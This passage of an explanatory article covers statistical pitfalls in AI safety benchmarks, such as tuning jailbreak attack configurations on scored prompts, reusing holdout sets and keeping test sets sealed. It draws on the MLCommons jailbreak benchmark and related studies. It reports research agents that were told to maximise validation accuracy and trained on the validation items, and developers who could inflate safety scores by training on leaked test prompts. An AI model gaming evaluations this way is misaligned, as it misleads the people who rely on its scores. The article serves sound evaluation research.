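# Pilot Results and Sealed Test Sets in AI Safety Benchmarks: When a Development Run Can Count as a Final Score

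## Pilots, development sets and sealed test sets

An AI safety benchmark is a standard set of test prompts and a procedure for sending them to an AI system and scoring the responses. Developers use the scores to find weaknesses in their systems, companies use them to choose between products, and regulators can use them when setting standards. Evaluators, the people who build and run a benchmark, rarely get it right the first time. They test it on a small scale, find problems such as an ambiguous prompt or a scoring program that mistakes some refusals for harmful answers, fix them and test again.

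These trial runs are called pilots or development runs. Their results look like those of a finished evaluation, with a percentage for each system. But evaluators can change the test after seeing the results of a trial run, and later percentages will partly reflect those changes. Some evaluators therefore set aside a portion of their prompts, called the sealed test set, and don't open it until they have settled everything else. They then run it once, under rules fixed beforehand, and report the result of the completed run as the system's final score.

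### The parts of a safety benchmark

*AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a chatbot safety benchmark from MLCommons, a consortium of companies and academic researchers. The benchmark has a written standard that defines 12 hazard categories, two sets of 12,000 prompts, an automated evaluator that classifies the responses, a grading scheme, and the software and organisation needed to run it. Other safety benchmarks have mostly the same parts under different names.

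The items are the prompts. In a benchmark that tests resistance to manipulation, each item begins as a seed prompt, a hazardous request in plain words. An attack is a method of rewriting the seed prompt so that a system that refuses the plain request may answer the rewritten one. Attacks often have adjustable settings, and an attack configuration is one choice of those settings. The system under test receives the prompts and is either a model alone or a model with its tools and filters. A judge, usually a classifier or another language model, labels each response as safe or unsafe. The score summarises these labels, most simply as the share of responses labelled unsafe.

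For attacked prompts, that share is the attack success rate. The formula in use is the one that Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, give:

attack success rate = unsafe responses to attacked prompts ÷ all scored responses to attacked prompts

Suppose evaluators apply an attack to 50 seed prompts and the judge marks 10 of the responses unsafe, an attack success rate of 20%. They then send the same prompts without the attack, and the judge marks 3 responses unsafe, a baseline of 6%. A reader needs both numbers because a system that already answers plain hazardous requests will show a high attack success rate even if the attack adds nothing.

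The judge is as much a part of a benchmark as the prompts are, so an evaluator who replaces the judge halfway through is in effect starting a different benchmark. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared eight attacks on three open-weight models under different scoring procedures. One group of attacks had a mean success rate of 96.0% under keyword matching and 2.7% when a language model judged the responses by published scoring instructions.

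### Four kinds of run

Evaluators make runs for different reasons, and the reason determines what they may change once the results are in.

| Run | What the evaluators want to learn | What may still change afterwards | What happens to the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering pilot | Whether the pipeline works | Code, time limits, file formats | The evaluators discard them |
| Exploratory probe | Which questions are worth asking | Hypotheses and study design | They suggest hypotheses for a later test |
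| Development run | Which attack configuration, judge or sample size to use | Attacks, judge, scoring rules, number of items | They guide those choices |
| Final run | How the system under test performs | Nothing in the test | They become the final score |

In a hypothetical benchmark, a team writes 500 seed prompts to test a chatbot, 50 in each of ten hazard categories. Before running anything, the team uses a script to draw 10 prompts at random from each category. These 100 prompts are the development set, and the team stores the other 400 in an encrypted file.

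For the engineering pilot, the team sends 20 of the development prompts and checks that each one arrives, that the software stores each response and that the judge returns a readable verdict. Two responses come back empty because of a connection fault, and the scoring code counts both as safe. The team corrects the code and deletes the responses without using them to measure how safe the chatbot is.

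The team next runs an exploratory probe on 40 development prompts from four of the categories. The chatbot responds unsafely to 6 of 10 attacked prompts in the privacy category and to 2 of 10 in each of the others. The team now suspects that the chatbot is weaker on privacy. The same ten prompts cannot confirm this, because ten is a small sample and the team singled out privacy only after seeing that its result stood out. The team records the suspicion as a hypothesis to test on the 40 privacy prompts in the encrypted file.

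In the development run, the team tries six configurations of its attack on all 100 development prompts. Reading the responses, the team finds that the judge marks a refusal as unsafe whenever the chatbot repeats the request before declining. The team rewrites the judge's instructions and rescores all the responses. The six success rates now range from 17% to 31%, and the team picks the configuration with the highest rate.

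Then the team freezes the configuration, the judge and the analysis, opens the file and runs the 400 prompts once. The judge marks 104 responses unsafe, so the final score is an attack success rate of 26%. If the team later strengthens the attack, 26% is still the final score for the original version, but the 400 prompts become development material for the strengthened one.

Real studies do not always keep the first two runs apart. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026), which measured how the software wrapped around a model affects its safety scores, explicitly separates them. Its main part had 60,112 scored evaluations. Gringras used an engineering pilot of about 130 cases per configuration, roughly 5% of the planned number, only to validate the pipeline and discarded it before the analysis. Separate probes with 50 cases per condition did shape the hypotheses of a later phase, and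 Gringras accepts that this makes the later results less novel as predictions. The plan for that phase called for fresh items, but all 600 items it used also appear in the main dataset. An engineering check can also be quite narrow. *SlowLab* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents that manage a year of experiments, repeated a development evaluation on a rented server and compared the output, bit for bit, with an earlier run on a desktop computer.

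The name that a run carries is a poor guide to its status:

- Reynolds (2026), in *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation*, uses "pilot" in the ordinary way, for a local trial on 18 items that the supplement labels as development items.
- In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) the pilot covers 14 released models under 11 configurations each, more models than the six in the later, prospective evaluation.
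- The pilot in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) consists of confirmatory runs on a test split, which in the terms of the table makes them final runs.

Pilot data can also end up in the main results. Gringras planned to exclude them from those of *IatroBench* (2026), a benchmark of what language models leave out of clinical answers, but 540 of the 785 scores from one of its scoring methods came from a pilot. The paper lists this as a deviation from the plan. Without such a note, an outside reader would be unlikely to notice. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) propose a common format for reporting evaluations and list pilots and held-out splits as separate items to document. However, their platform leaves pilot runs to preregistration records because it collects only what is likely to appear in published documents.

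### Private, held-out and sealed

"Private," "held-out" and "sealed" mean different things, though benchmark papers use the words loosely and sometimes interchangeably. Items are private if outsiders cannot see them, held-out if nobody has used them for tuning, and sealed if nobody who can still change the evaluation or the system has seen results on them.

A prompt set can be private without being held out. If the team in the example had kept all 500 prompts on its own server and compared its six configurations on all of them, no outsider would have seen the prompts, but the score would have come from the same prompts the team used to select the attack. Held-out prompts can also be public. The MLCommons jailbreak benchmark takes its scored seed prompts from a public practice set but chooses its attack configurations on other prompts, so the seeds are held out from that choice.

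Held-out items are no longer sealed once someone who can still change the test sees results from them. Suppose the team's software displays a running total during the final run, and after 150 of the 400 prompts, a team member who can still edit the judge's instructions notices that the rate is far below the 31% from development. If nobody edits the instructions, the prompts remain held-out, because nothing was tuned on them. But they are no longer sealed, and readers have only the team's word that seeing the early results had no effect.

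A test set hidden from the public can still be exposed to the owner of the model being tested. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) points out that evaluators who test a commercial model through its owner's interface send their private prompts to that owner in plain text. The owner is the only organisation able to retrain the model, and even a contract or a no-logging arrangement may not prevent the prompts from accidentally leaking into later training. *GUIGuard-Bench* (2026), which tests how well agents that operate a computer screen protect privacy, has a rule that its private set should stay unused if the provider cannot give an adequate guarantee against retaining or reusing the material.

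Sealing a test set depends mostly on the order of events. Cruz and Aji (2026), in *LLM Olympiad*, propose an examination for language models in which only a small committee can open the tasks, developers freeze their systems before scoring begins, and the organisers publish a hash of the encrypted task file. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and any later change to the file would produce a different one. The organisers release everything after the event, whereas a closed benchmark may stay secret for years while developers test against it repeatedly. A test set can also serve as a sealed test only once. In *Readable Is Not Steerable* (2026), a study of how neural networks represent fluids, a frozen script opened each held-out set exactly once, and the paper describes the sets as retired or spent afterwards.

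### Errors in two directions

When evaluators tune attacks on the items they score, the system under test looks less safe against those attacks than it is. Part of the 31% in the example reflects a strong configuration, and part reflects how well that configuration happened to suit those 100 prompts. That lucky fit does not carry over to new prompts. Tuning on one system can similarly distort comparisons between systems. Maple and colleagues warn that a model used to choose their attack configurations may look worse than the others.

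The invented 26% estimates how often one fixed configuration succeeds on prompts of one kind. It is not an upper bound on a determined attacker's success rate. Ghosh and colleagues state that an expert who adapted attacks to a specific model would get a substantially higher rate of unsafe responses than they measured with their benchmark. Measuring that attacker's success requires a test whose procedure includes adapting attacks to the system. Reporting the tuned 31% as though it came from fresh prompts would not give a sound estimate of either success rate.

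System developers, by contrast, can make a system look safer than it is if they can see the test items. They may train on the items deliberately, or the items may enter the training data from web pages. In *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons*, Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) warned that a model could score well by repeating the correct answers to their published prompts while keeping critical weaknesses.

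The best measurements of the effect come from tests of ability, where leaked items push scores up. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) found that one model, MiMo-V2.5-Base, reproduced 73.8% of HumanEval, a public set of programming problems, while two other models reproduced 9.1% and 6.7%. These figures show exposure to the test, but they don't measure how much that exposure raised scores. Cruz and Aji cite a more direct comparison: researchers wrote new school mathematics problems to match a well-known public set, and accuracy fell by up to 13% for some model families. Leaked items probably raise scores on safety tests too, but the size of the increase could be quite different.

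Developers keep some advantage even when the test items are hidden. Cruz and Aji also cite evidence that companies tried up to 27 private variants of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, and disclosed only the best. A developer who can submit many versions to a hidden safety test can do the same without reading the prompts.

A published score can contain both kinds of error, and an evaluator cannot assume they cancel out, since they may differ in size. The effect of changing the judge is even harder to predict, because a fix made after looking at the scored responses can raise or lower the score.

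### Three questions to ask of any result

Labels are unreliable, so a reader has to determine a result's status from the facts of the run: what the evaluators or developers could still change when the results came in, what they had already seen, and how much of the planned run they finished.

The early MLCommons benchmark that Vidgen and colleagues describe contained 43,090 prompts, and they tested more than a dozen models on it. The work was expensive and produced a full report. But the hazard categories, prompts and grading were all still open to revision, and anybody could read the prompts. So Vidgen and colleagues rightly removed the models' names and told readers not to use the results to assess safety.

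The software for the formal run of *SlowLab* would start only if 167 locked files matched their recorded hashes, and the researchers locked the analysis code before any formal score existed. All 480 planned campaigns and 2,880 evaluations finished, but a defect in the software that called the model caused one branch to need more than the two retries the plan allowed. The paper reports the decision to let that branch continue.

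## Why a score on items used for tuning is biased

Even an honest evaluator who tests several configurations on the same prompts and reports the highest success rate will usually report too high a figure, because that rate partly reflects a lucky fit to those prompts, as in the earlier chatbot example. A short calculation gives an estimate of the excess, which depends mainly on the number of configurations and the number of prompts.

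### The best of twenty configurations

Suppose twenty configurations are equally strong, and each would succeed 30% of the time over an unlimited supply of prompts. An evaluator tests each of them on 15 prompts. The standard error of a measured rate, which is roughly its typical distance from the true rate, is:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) ÷ n) = √(0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 15) ≈ 0.118

Here p is the true success rate and n is the number of prompts, so a measured rate is typically off by about 12 percentage points. The evaluator keeps the highest of the twenty rates. If the errors are independent of one another and roughly follow a normal distribution, the evaluator can expect that rate to be:

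expected highest rate ≈ p + c × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

The factor c is the average value of the largest of k independent draws from a standard normal distribution, where k is the number of configurations. It is 0.56 for two configurations, 1.27 for six, 1.87 for twenty and 2.51 for a hundred. With twenty configurations and 15 prompts, the expected highest rate is 30 + 1.87 × 11.8, or about 52%. With 264 prompts, the standard error falls to 2.8 points and the expected highest rate falls to about 35%.

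The normal approximation is crude for 15 prompts because a measured rate can only move in steps of 6.7 points. An exact calculation with the binomial distribution gives 53%. By the same calculation, at least one of the twenty configurations would succeed on 7 or more of its 15 prompts in 94% of repetitions, so the error occurs reliably.

The table gives the expected highest rate for other combinations when every configuration truly succeeds 30% of the time.

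| Prompts | Best of 6 | Best of 20 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 45% | 52% | 60% |
| 50 | 38% | 42% | 46% |
| 100 | 36% | 39% | 41% |
| 264 | 34% | 35% | 37% |
| 1,000 | 32% | 33% | 34% |

Quadrupling the number of prompts halves the excess. The number of configurations matters less, because c grows slowly as that number rises. In the example from the previous section, a team picked the best of six configurations on 100 prompts, and its success rate fell from 31% in development to 26% on the sealed prompts. Picking the best of six equally strong configurations would produce a drop of about that size.

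The same formula applies to a developer who wants a low rate. If twenty versions of a chatbot all respond unsafely to 30% of attacked prompts, and the developer tests each on 264 prompts and publishes the lowest result, the published rate will be about 25%.

Evaluators can also make the effect worse without running any more tests. If they divide the 264 prompts into twelve hazard categories of 22 and pick the best of the twenty configurations in each, every choice rests on only 22 prompts, and the average of the twelve winning rates will be about 48% instead of 35%. If they instead count a prompt as a success when any of the twenty configurations worked on it, the rate rises to 99.9%, because twenty independent attempts almost never all fail. They can fairly report that figure as the success rate of an attacker who has twenty tries at every prompt, but not as the success rate of any one attack.

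### Real differences and correlated errors

Configurations in a real pilot are rarely all equal, so picking the best one is still worthwhile. Suppose their true success rates average 30% with a standard deviation of 10 points, and both the true rates and the measurement errors are normally distributed. With 15 prompts, the highest-scoring of twenty configurations will have a measured rate of about 59% on average, but a true rate of about 42%. With 264 prompts, the averages will be about 49% and 48%. A larger development set therefore yields a stronger attack on average, with a measured rate closer to its true rate.

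The excess is also smaller when the configurations' errors are correlated. Evaluators usually run all their configurations on the same prompts, and the system may handle a given prompt badly under most of them. The measured rates then tend to be too high together or too low together, so one configuration is less likely to stand out by luck. If every pair of configurations has errors with correlation r, the excess is multiplied by √(1 − r). In the example with 15 prompts, a correlation of 0.5 lowers the expected highest rate from 52% to 46%, and a correlation of 0.8 lowers it to 40%.

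Correlation doesn't make the score itself more precise, though. If the 15 prompts are unusually easy for an attacker, all twenty rates will be too high, and the evaluator can discover this only by testing on new prompts.

### Adaptive reuse

In the calculation so far, the evaluator had a list of twenty configurations before seeing any result. In most development work, the evaluator instead tests one configuration, looks at the result, changes something and tests again on the same prompts. This is called adaptive reuse, and in the worst case it allows much larger errors.

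According to *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021), if k tests on a test set of n items are all chosen in advance, the largest error among them is of order √(log k ÷ n). If each test can depend on earlier results, the largest error can be of order √(k ÷ n). Going from 20 tests to 200 multiplies the first by about 1.3 and the second by about 3.2.

The first bound comes from adding up probabilities. For a single test with a yes/no outcome on each item, a standard inequality puts the chance of an error larger than ε at no more than 2e^(−2nε²). With k tests, the chance that any of them misses by that much is at most k times as large. Setting this chance equal to δ and solving for ε gives:

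ε = √(ln(2k ÷ δ) ÷ 2n)

With 20 tests and 264 prompts, we can be 95% confident that all twenty measured rates are within about 11 points of the true rates. With 15 prompts the margin is 47 points, which is close to useless. These margins are larger than the expected excess in the table because they should hold in nearly every repetition.

Adaptive tests create many more possibilities to cover, which Hardt and Recht picture as a tree. The first test can have n + 1 different results, from no successes to n successes, and each result may lead the evaluator to a different second test. Each of those also has n + 1 possible results, so after k rounds the tree contains up to about (n + 1)^k tests. The evaluator runs only k of them, but the prompts determine which k, so a guarantee has to cover the whole tree. The logarithm of (n + 1)^k is k × log(n + 1), which is why k appears in the formula without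 a logarithm.

That only proves that the error can't be larger than roughly √(k ÷ n). To show that it can get that large, Hardt and Recht describe a strategy for a test set with hidden yes/no answers. An analyst generates k sets of random guesses, asks for the score of each, keeps those that scored better than half and takes a majority vote among them. Each kept set is right slightly more often than chance on these items, by an amount of order 1 ÷ √n. Over k votes, these advantages add up in proportion to k, while the random variation in the vote grows only with √k. The majority vote therefore beats chance by an amount of order √(k ÷ n) on the test set, but does no better than chance on new items.

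### Overfitting a holdout that contains no signal

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, showed the same effect with a procedure that an ordinary analyst might follow. They gave each item 10,000 random attributes and set its label by a simulated coin toss. The attributes could not predict the label, so no classifier could be right more than 50% of the time on new data.

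The simulation used 10,000 items for training and another 10,000 as a holdout set, which is data kept aside for checking results. The simulated analyst looked for attributes that correlated with the label in the training set, then kept only those whose correlation had the same sign in both sets and was above a minimum size in each. The analyst built a classifier from the strongest 500 and measured its accuracy on the same holdout, where it scored over 63%. Over 100 repetitions, the standard deviation was below half a percentage point, so the accuracy was consistently this high.

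The analyst used the holdout only to check attributes and score the classifier, and never looked at individual items in it. But by checking attributes this way, the analyst had already selected ones that happened to fit the holdout, so the final score was no longer independent. Dwork and colleagues point out that cross-validation, in which analysts rotate the data between training and testing, would not have solved the problem, because the analyst would still have chosen the attributes and scored the classifier on the same data.

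### Thresholdout

Dwork and colleagues also designed an algorithm, Thresholdout, that lets an analyst use a holdout many times. The analyst has free access to the training set but can reach the holdout only through the algorithm. A query is any quantity between 0 and 1 averaged over the items, such as the share of predictions that are correct. Whoever sets up the algorithm chooses a threshold, a noise level and a budget, and it then works as follows:

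1. The algorithm adds random noise to the threshold.
2. The analyst submits a query. If no budget remains, the algorithm refuses to answer.
3. The algorithm computes the average on the training set and on the holdout, and compares the difference between them with the noisy threshold plus a fresh amount of noise.
4. If the difference is no larger than that, the algorithm returns the training average. The analyst learns only that the two sets roughly agree.
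5. If the difference is larger, the algorithm returns the holdout average with some noise added. It then reduces the budget by one and draws new noise for the threshold.

An evaluator could use the development set as the training set and a second set of prompts as the holdout. If the threshold is 4 points and we ignore the noise, the evaluator would get the answer 31% for a configuration with success rates of 31% in development and 29% on the holdout. For a configuration with 52% in development and 30% on the holdout, the evaluator would get an answer near 30% and use up one unit of the budget.

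The algorithm protects the holdout by releasing very little about it. Most answers reveal only that the two averages are close, and the noise hides the influence of individual items, so an analyst cannot gradually adapt to them. In the experiment without signal, Thresholdout kept the analyst from overfitting and gave a valid estimate of the classifier's accuracy, though the estimate could be off by up to 4 points because that was the threshold. In a second experiment, 20 of the attributes carried some information about the label, and the analyst still found a good classifier.

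With a large holdout, the formal guarantee covers many queries. Their number can grow exponentially with the number of items, as long as few of the queries overfit. But for just 20 queries, a maximum error of 10 points, 95% confidence and a budget of one, the formula in the main theorem requires about 1.1 million holdout items. Dwork and colleagues say that the settings in the proof are not meant for direct use, and they ran their own experiment with looser settings and a holdout of 10,000 items. For a benchmark with a few hundred prompts, Thresholdout is a sensible way to limit what evaluators see, but it provides no useful guarantee.

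### Evidence that reuse often does little harm

Machine learning researchers have tuned systems against the same few public image collections for years. If worst-case reuse were common, these test sets should have become worthless long ago. To measure the effect of this reuse, Recht and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two widely used collections of labelled photographs, following the original procedures as closely as they could.

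Every model did worse on the new photographs. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) gives the drops as 3–15% on CIFAR-10 and 11–14% on ImageNet. However, models that did better on the old test set also did better on the new one, and Hardt and Recht note that newer models kept their advantage even though their developers had more time to adapt to the old set. This suggests that the new photographs were somewhat harder or different, and that overfitting explains little of the drop.

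*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019) reports a similar result for more than one hundred Kaggle competitions. Participants could check their progress against one holdout set throughout each contest, and a separate set, used only once, decided the final ranking. A comparison of the two rankings showed little evidence of substantial overfitting.

One reason is that models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with the 62% expected if their mistakes were independent. For models of equal accuracy, that level of agreement corresponds to a correlation of about 0.6 between their mistakes, which would cut the excess in the best-of-twenty formula by a little over a third.

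The number of possible answers also affects how easily a test set can be overfitted. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) shows that the number of queries an attacker needs to reach a given amount of overfitting grows at least in proportion to the number of classes, a protection that a yes/no test lacks. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and a test set of 50,000 images, the paper's most effective attack made 5,000 queries and overfitted by only about 3%.

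Publication habits may also limit this bias. Hardt and Recht suggest that researchers mostly care whether a model beats the previous best and ignore smaller changes, so they take less information from the test set than they could. An algorithm called the Ladder enforces this habit by reporting a new score only when a model beats the previous best by a set margin.

### Tuning directly on the test set

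Fregonara and colleagues measured the effect of using the test set to choose hyperparameters, which are settings fixed before training a model, such as how quickly it adjusts to its training data. The textbook rule is to choose them on a validation set and save the test set for the end.

The experiment covered two image or signal tasks and three language tasks, with eight types of model on each. For each type on each task, the researchers made 30 runs. In every run they drew new training, validation and test sets and trained 30 models with randomly chosen settings, for a total of 36,000 models. They then picked the model with the best validation score and the one with the best test score, and compared their test scores. The validation and test sets were random halves of the same material, so the average gap between these two test scores is how much tuning on the test set exaggerates accuracy.

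| Task | Test items per run | Average gap, by model type | Runs with no gap | Changes in ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | about 11,040 | 0.08–0.18 points | 48.3% | None |
| CoLA (grammar) | about 1,763 | 0.20–0.85 points | 20.0% | One adjacent pair |
| MRPC (paraphrases) | about 750 | 0.99–1.58 points | 12.9% | One adjacent pair |
| MNIST-1D (digit signals) | about 736 | 0.72–1.56 points | 41.2% | None |
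| RTE (logical entailment) | about 509 | 1.26–2.81 points | 25.8% | None |

Tuning on the test set gave a small but statistically significant advantage for all 40 combinations of task and model type. In many runs, both methods picked the same model. The gaps are also well below what the best-of-k formula predicts for 30 equally good and independent models, which is about 4 points on RTE and about half a point on CIFAR-10. Most of this shortfall is probably because some settings were better than others and the models shared errors.

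On a separate set of 2,000 new photographs, the CIFAR-10 models chosen on the validation set averaged 86.16% accuracy and those chosen on the test set averaged 86.12%. The advantage from choosing models on the test set had disappeared, as expected if it came only from luck.

Fregonara and colleagues conclude that researchers should feel free to tune on the test set if they report it openly, because the gap was usually smaller than the variation between runs and the rankings hardly changed. The finding about rankings is useful, but the comparison with variation between runs is less reassuring than it sounds. That variation can raise or lower a score and averages out over many runs, whereas selection always pushes in the same direction. The researchers also acknowledge that they searched at random, so no choice depended on an earlier result, and that they studied one round of tuning at a time.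 A person who adjusts settings after each result, or a whole field that does so for years, could overfit more.

### Compression in automated research agents

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, studied adaptive reuse with AI agents that write training code, train a model, look at its validation score and decide what to try next. They hypothesized that successful strategies can be described in a few words. A description that short can't contain much information about the peculiarities of a validation set.

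An agent called the explorer searched for good models on eight datasets. A second agent compressed each successful strategy into a prompt of 32 or 64 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A third agent, the reproducer, received this prompt and the training data but had no access to the validation set or the explorer's code. With 32-token prompts, reproducers came within 5% of the explorer's performance or exceeded it in 38 of 41 cases.

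In another experiment, the explorer no longer saw its score and learned only whether each new model beat the best so far. It did as well as before or slightly better on all eight datasets. This restriction also allows a statistical guarantee, because a short series of yes/no answers can lead to only a limited number of models. With 5,000 validation items, 50 tests and at most seven improvements, the general version of the guarantee limits the error to 2.4 points for the first model and 4.7 points for the seventh.

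Bertran and colleagues then tried to make the agents overfit. They gave the agents the validation items and told them to do whatever it took to maximise validation accuracy. On several tasks they also used smaller validation sets or added wrong labels. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out result, often because the agents had trained on the validation items. In all 38 cases, reproducers working from a 128-token prompt failed to match the inflated result, and they also fell short in 6 of the other 64. An advantage that depends on particular items therefore seems hard to pass on in a short description, which makes compression a promising check for overfitting.

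### Whether this carries over to safety benchmarks

The reassuring evidence comes from tests of ability, mostly with large test sets. Extending it to safety benchmarks is an inference, and several conditions that limited the bias in those studies are weaker or absent in safety testing.

The number of items makes the clearest difference. Fregonara and colleagues measured gaps of around a tenth of a point with 11,040 test items and between one and three points with about 509. The tasks and models also differed, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, but its direction agrees with the theory. For twenty fixed configurations, a reasonable estimate of the excess is 3 to 5 points on 264 prompts and 14 to 22 points on 15 prompts. The lower figures assume the same correlation as among the ImageNet models. The limits guaranteed by Bertran and colleagues also grow, from 2.4 and 4.7 points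 with 5,000 items to about 10 and 20 points with 264 prompts.

Safety benchmarks usually record each response as safe or unsafe. The result on multiple classes does not directly apply to them, because it concerns analysts who guess hidden labels, not evaluators who choose attacks. But binary scoring produces the largest standard error for a given number of prompts, because yes/no outcomes vary more than any other outcomes on a scale from 0 to 1 with the same average. Judges that assign graded scores could reduce this error, if the grades were meaningful.

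Similarity between attacks is harder to predict. Configurations of one method that differ only in a minor setting probably succeed on many of the same prompts, so their errors should be highly correlated. The errors of unrelated methods may be only weakly correlated. Evaluators can calculate the correlation from the results for each prompt in their own development run. Until they do, the formula for independent errors is the more cautious choice.

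Evaluators who choose attacks are also deliberately searching for the worst case. The random search in the experiment on test-set tuning is a poor model of an evaluator who reads the responses, finds the prompts on which the attack failed and revises it. That evaluator has some of the access that the agents had when Bertran and colleagues made them overfit, although those agents could train on the validation items, which is a much more powerful way to exploit the items.

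Still, searching for strong attacks differs from searching for quirks in the prompt set. An attack that rewrites every prompt by one fixed rule has a short description and should work about as well on new prompts, while an attack worded separately for each prompt has far more room to overfit. The compression studies make this distinction plausible for attacks but did not test it.

The finding that rankings survive test tuning depends on tuning every model in the same way. If evaluators choose an attack using one system and then apply it to ten others, the system used for tuning may drop in the ranking, as Maple and colleagues warned. Even stable rankings are of limited help when a company or regulator has set a maximum acceptable rate of unsafe responses, because an error of 4 points can decide whether a system passes.

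Judge errors may be the most troublesome difference, because new prompts do not necessarily remove them. Suppose twenty configurations all truly succeed 30% of the time, and the judge catches every unsafe response but also marks some safe ones as unsafe. It mislabels 5% of the safe responses from most configurations, but 20% from one whose responses look alarming. The measured success rates will be about 34% for most configurations and 44% for that one. An evaluator who picks the highest rate will tend to pick the configuration with the most judge errors. On sealed prompts with the same judge, it will again score about 44%, so the result will seem confirmed. The evaluator can find the error only by having people check a sample of that configuration's responses.

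## Tuning attacks, prompts and judges on separate material

Before the final run, the builders of a jailbreak benchmark tune the attacks, the seed prompts, the judge and the settings under which the systems answer. Using fresh prompts in the final run helps protect the score from attacks that were chosen because they happened to work well on the tuning prompts. It does much less to protect the score from errors in the judge, or from the builders testing a model they also tuned on. The MLCommons jailbreak benchmark is a useful example because Maple and colleagues describe most of their choices, including one that broke their own rule.

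### Design and headline results

The MLCommons benchmark tests eight open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, on 264 seed prompts, 24 in each of eleven hazard categories. The models receive the seed prompts both in plain form and as rewritten by jailbreaks, which are attacks meant to get past a refusal. Every test consists of one message and one response.

The judge is a group of language models working in stages. It checks for a refusal, then gives the response two scores from 0 to 2, one for how far it treats the hazardous behaviour as acceptable and one for how much practical help it gives. In most categories, a response that scores 2 on either scale is judged unsafe.

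By this standard, 11.08% of responses to plain prompts and 18.65% of responses to attacked prompts were unsafe. Maple and colleagues call the difference, 7.57 percentage points, the resilience gap. An earlier version of the benchmark had a gap of 19.8 points for text systems. The models, prompts, attacks and judge all changed between versions, so the smaller gap doesn't show that models have become safer.

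The average also hides a large difference between smaller and larger models. The three smaller models, with up to 31 billion parameters, had a mean gap of about 21 points, while three of the five larger ones had negative gaps, meaning the judge flagged them less often under attack. These three may have recognised the attacks, or misunderstood the rewritten prompts and answered harmlessly. The judge may also have misread unusual responses. The published results are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

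Some of the figures for single hazards are based on very few responses. In the violent crimes category, the unsafe rate rose from 1.56% to 16.67%. Running 24 prompts on eight models gave 192 plain responses in that category, so the 1.56% represents three responses. The attacks also differed in strength. The most successful category averaged 35.7%, and several others averaged between 12% and 15%.

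### Choosing attack configurations on fifteen prompts

To choose the settings for each attack, the MLCommons team applied a range of documented configurations to about 15 development prompts, roughly one per hazard category. They sent the resulting prompts to Gemma 2 9B Instruct, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-Turbo. Human reviewers and language models judged the responses, and the team kept the configurations with the highest success rates across the three models. None of the development prompts contributed to the published results.

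With only fifteen prompts, the best of twenty equally strong configurations would look about 20 points stronger than it is, by the calculation in the previous section. This excess did not enter the published scores, because the team measured the chosen configurations on other prompts. But with so few prompts to select on, the team may have picked mediocre configurations over better ones, which would make every model look safer.

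Using three models helps somewhat. Each configuration produces up to 45 responses, but the models often respond similarly to the same prompt, so the responses provide less information than 45 independent tests would. A team with a larger budget could use 15 prompts to discard the clearly weak configurations, then compare the remaining three or four on another 100. At a success rate of 30%, the standard error would fall from about 12 percentage points to less than 5.

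Evaluators also cannot replace the development run with the success rates in the papers that introduced the attacks. Maple and colleagues could not reproduce some of those rates. Some papers count any response that isn't an explicit refusal as a success, while others count only responses that fulfil the hazardous request. Several of the attacks are years old, and their inventors tested them on models that were easier to manipulate.

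Some attacks produce an invalid or incomplete prompt for a particular seed. The MLCommons rule is to replace such a prompt with a valid one from a different attack in the same category. This is reasonable as long as whoever declares a prompt invalid has seen only the prompt. If they have also seen the response, they can replace defective prompts that failed and keep equally defective ones that succeeded.

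### Why tuning models must stay out of the results

An attack can be overfitted to a particular model, just as it can be to a particular set of prompts. Suppose a team compares two attack configurations on model A. The first succeeds 45% of the time on A and 25% of the time on every other model. The second succeeds 30% of the time on all of them. The team picks the first, and on new prompts it again succeeds 45% of the time on A and 25% of the time on the others. With the second configuration, all the models would have tied.

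The comparison is unfair because the team tuned on Model A and nobody searched for the other models' weaknesses in the same way. That is the only reason Model A looks 20 points worse than its competitors. More prompts would measure the 45% more precisely but would not remove the gap, because Model A's weakness is real and will appear on any prompts of the same kind.

Averaging over several tuning models makes this less severe, but each of them still influences the choice. Some attacks also use a model to write their prompts and revise them until they work on that model, which gives an even closer fit. Maple and colleagues therefore exclude from testing any model used to create attacks or choose their configurations. They also exclude models that form part of the judge.

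The rule applies to individual models, so relatives of the tuning models can stay in the panel. The panel included two newer Gemma models and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which may share weaknesses with the Gemma and DeepSeek models used for tuning. Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro both had negative gaps, so tuning on their relatives did not obviously disadvantage them, though it could still have had a small effect.

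### The Qwen overlap

One model was an exception to the rule. An attack used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to generate its prompts, and the systems under test included a compressed version of the same model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-Turbo. The Turbo version was also one of the three models used to choose configurations. Maple and colleagues noticed the overlap after collecting the responses. They kept both the Turbo version and the attack, disclosed the problem and warned that the Turbo version's resilience gap may be too high.

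They also gave a limit on the damage. Let R be the model's average unsafe rate over eleven equally weighted attacks, and r its rate under the affected attack. The eleven rates add up to 11R, so the average of the other ten is (11R − r) ÷ 10. Removing the affected attack therefore lowers the model's rate by:

R − (11R − r) ÷ 10 = (r − R) ÷ 10

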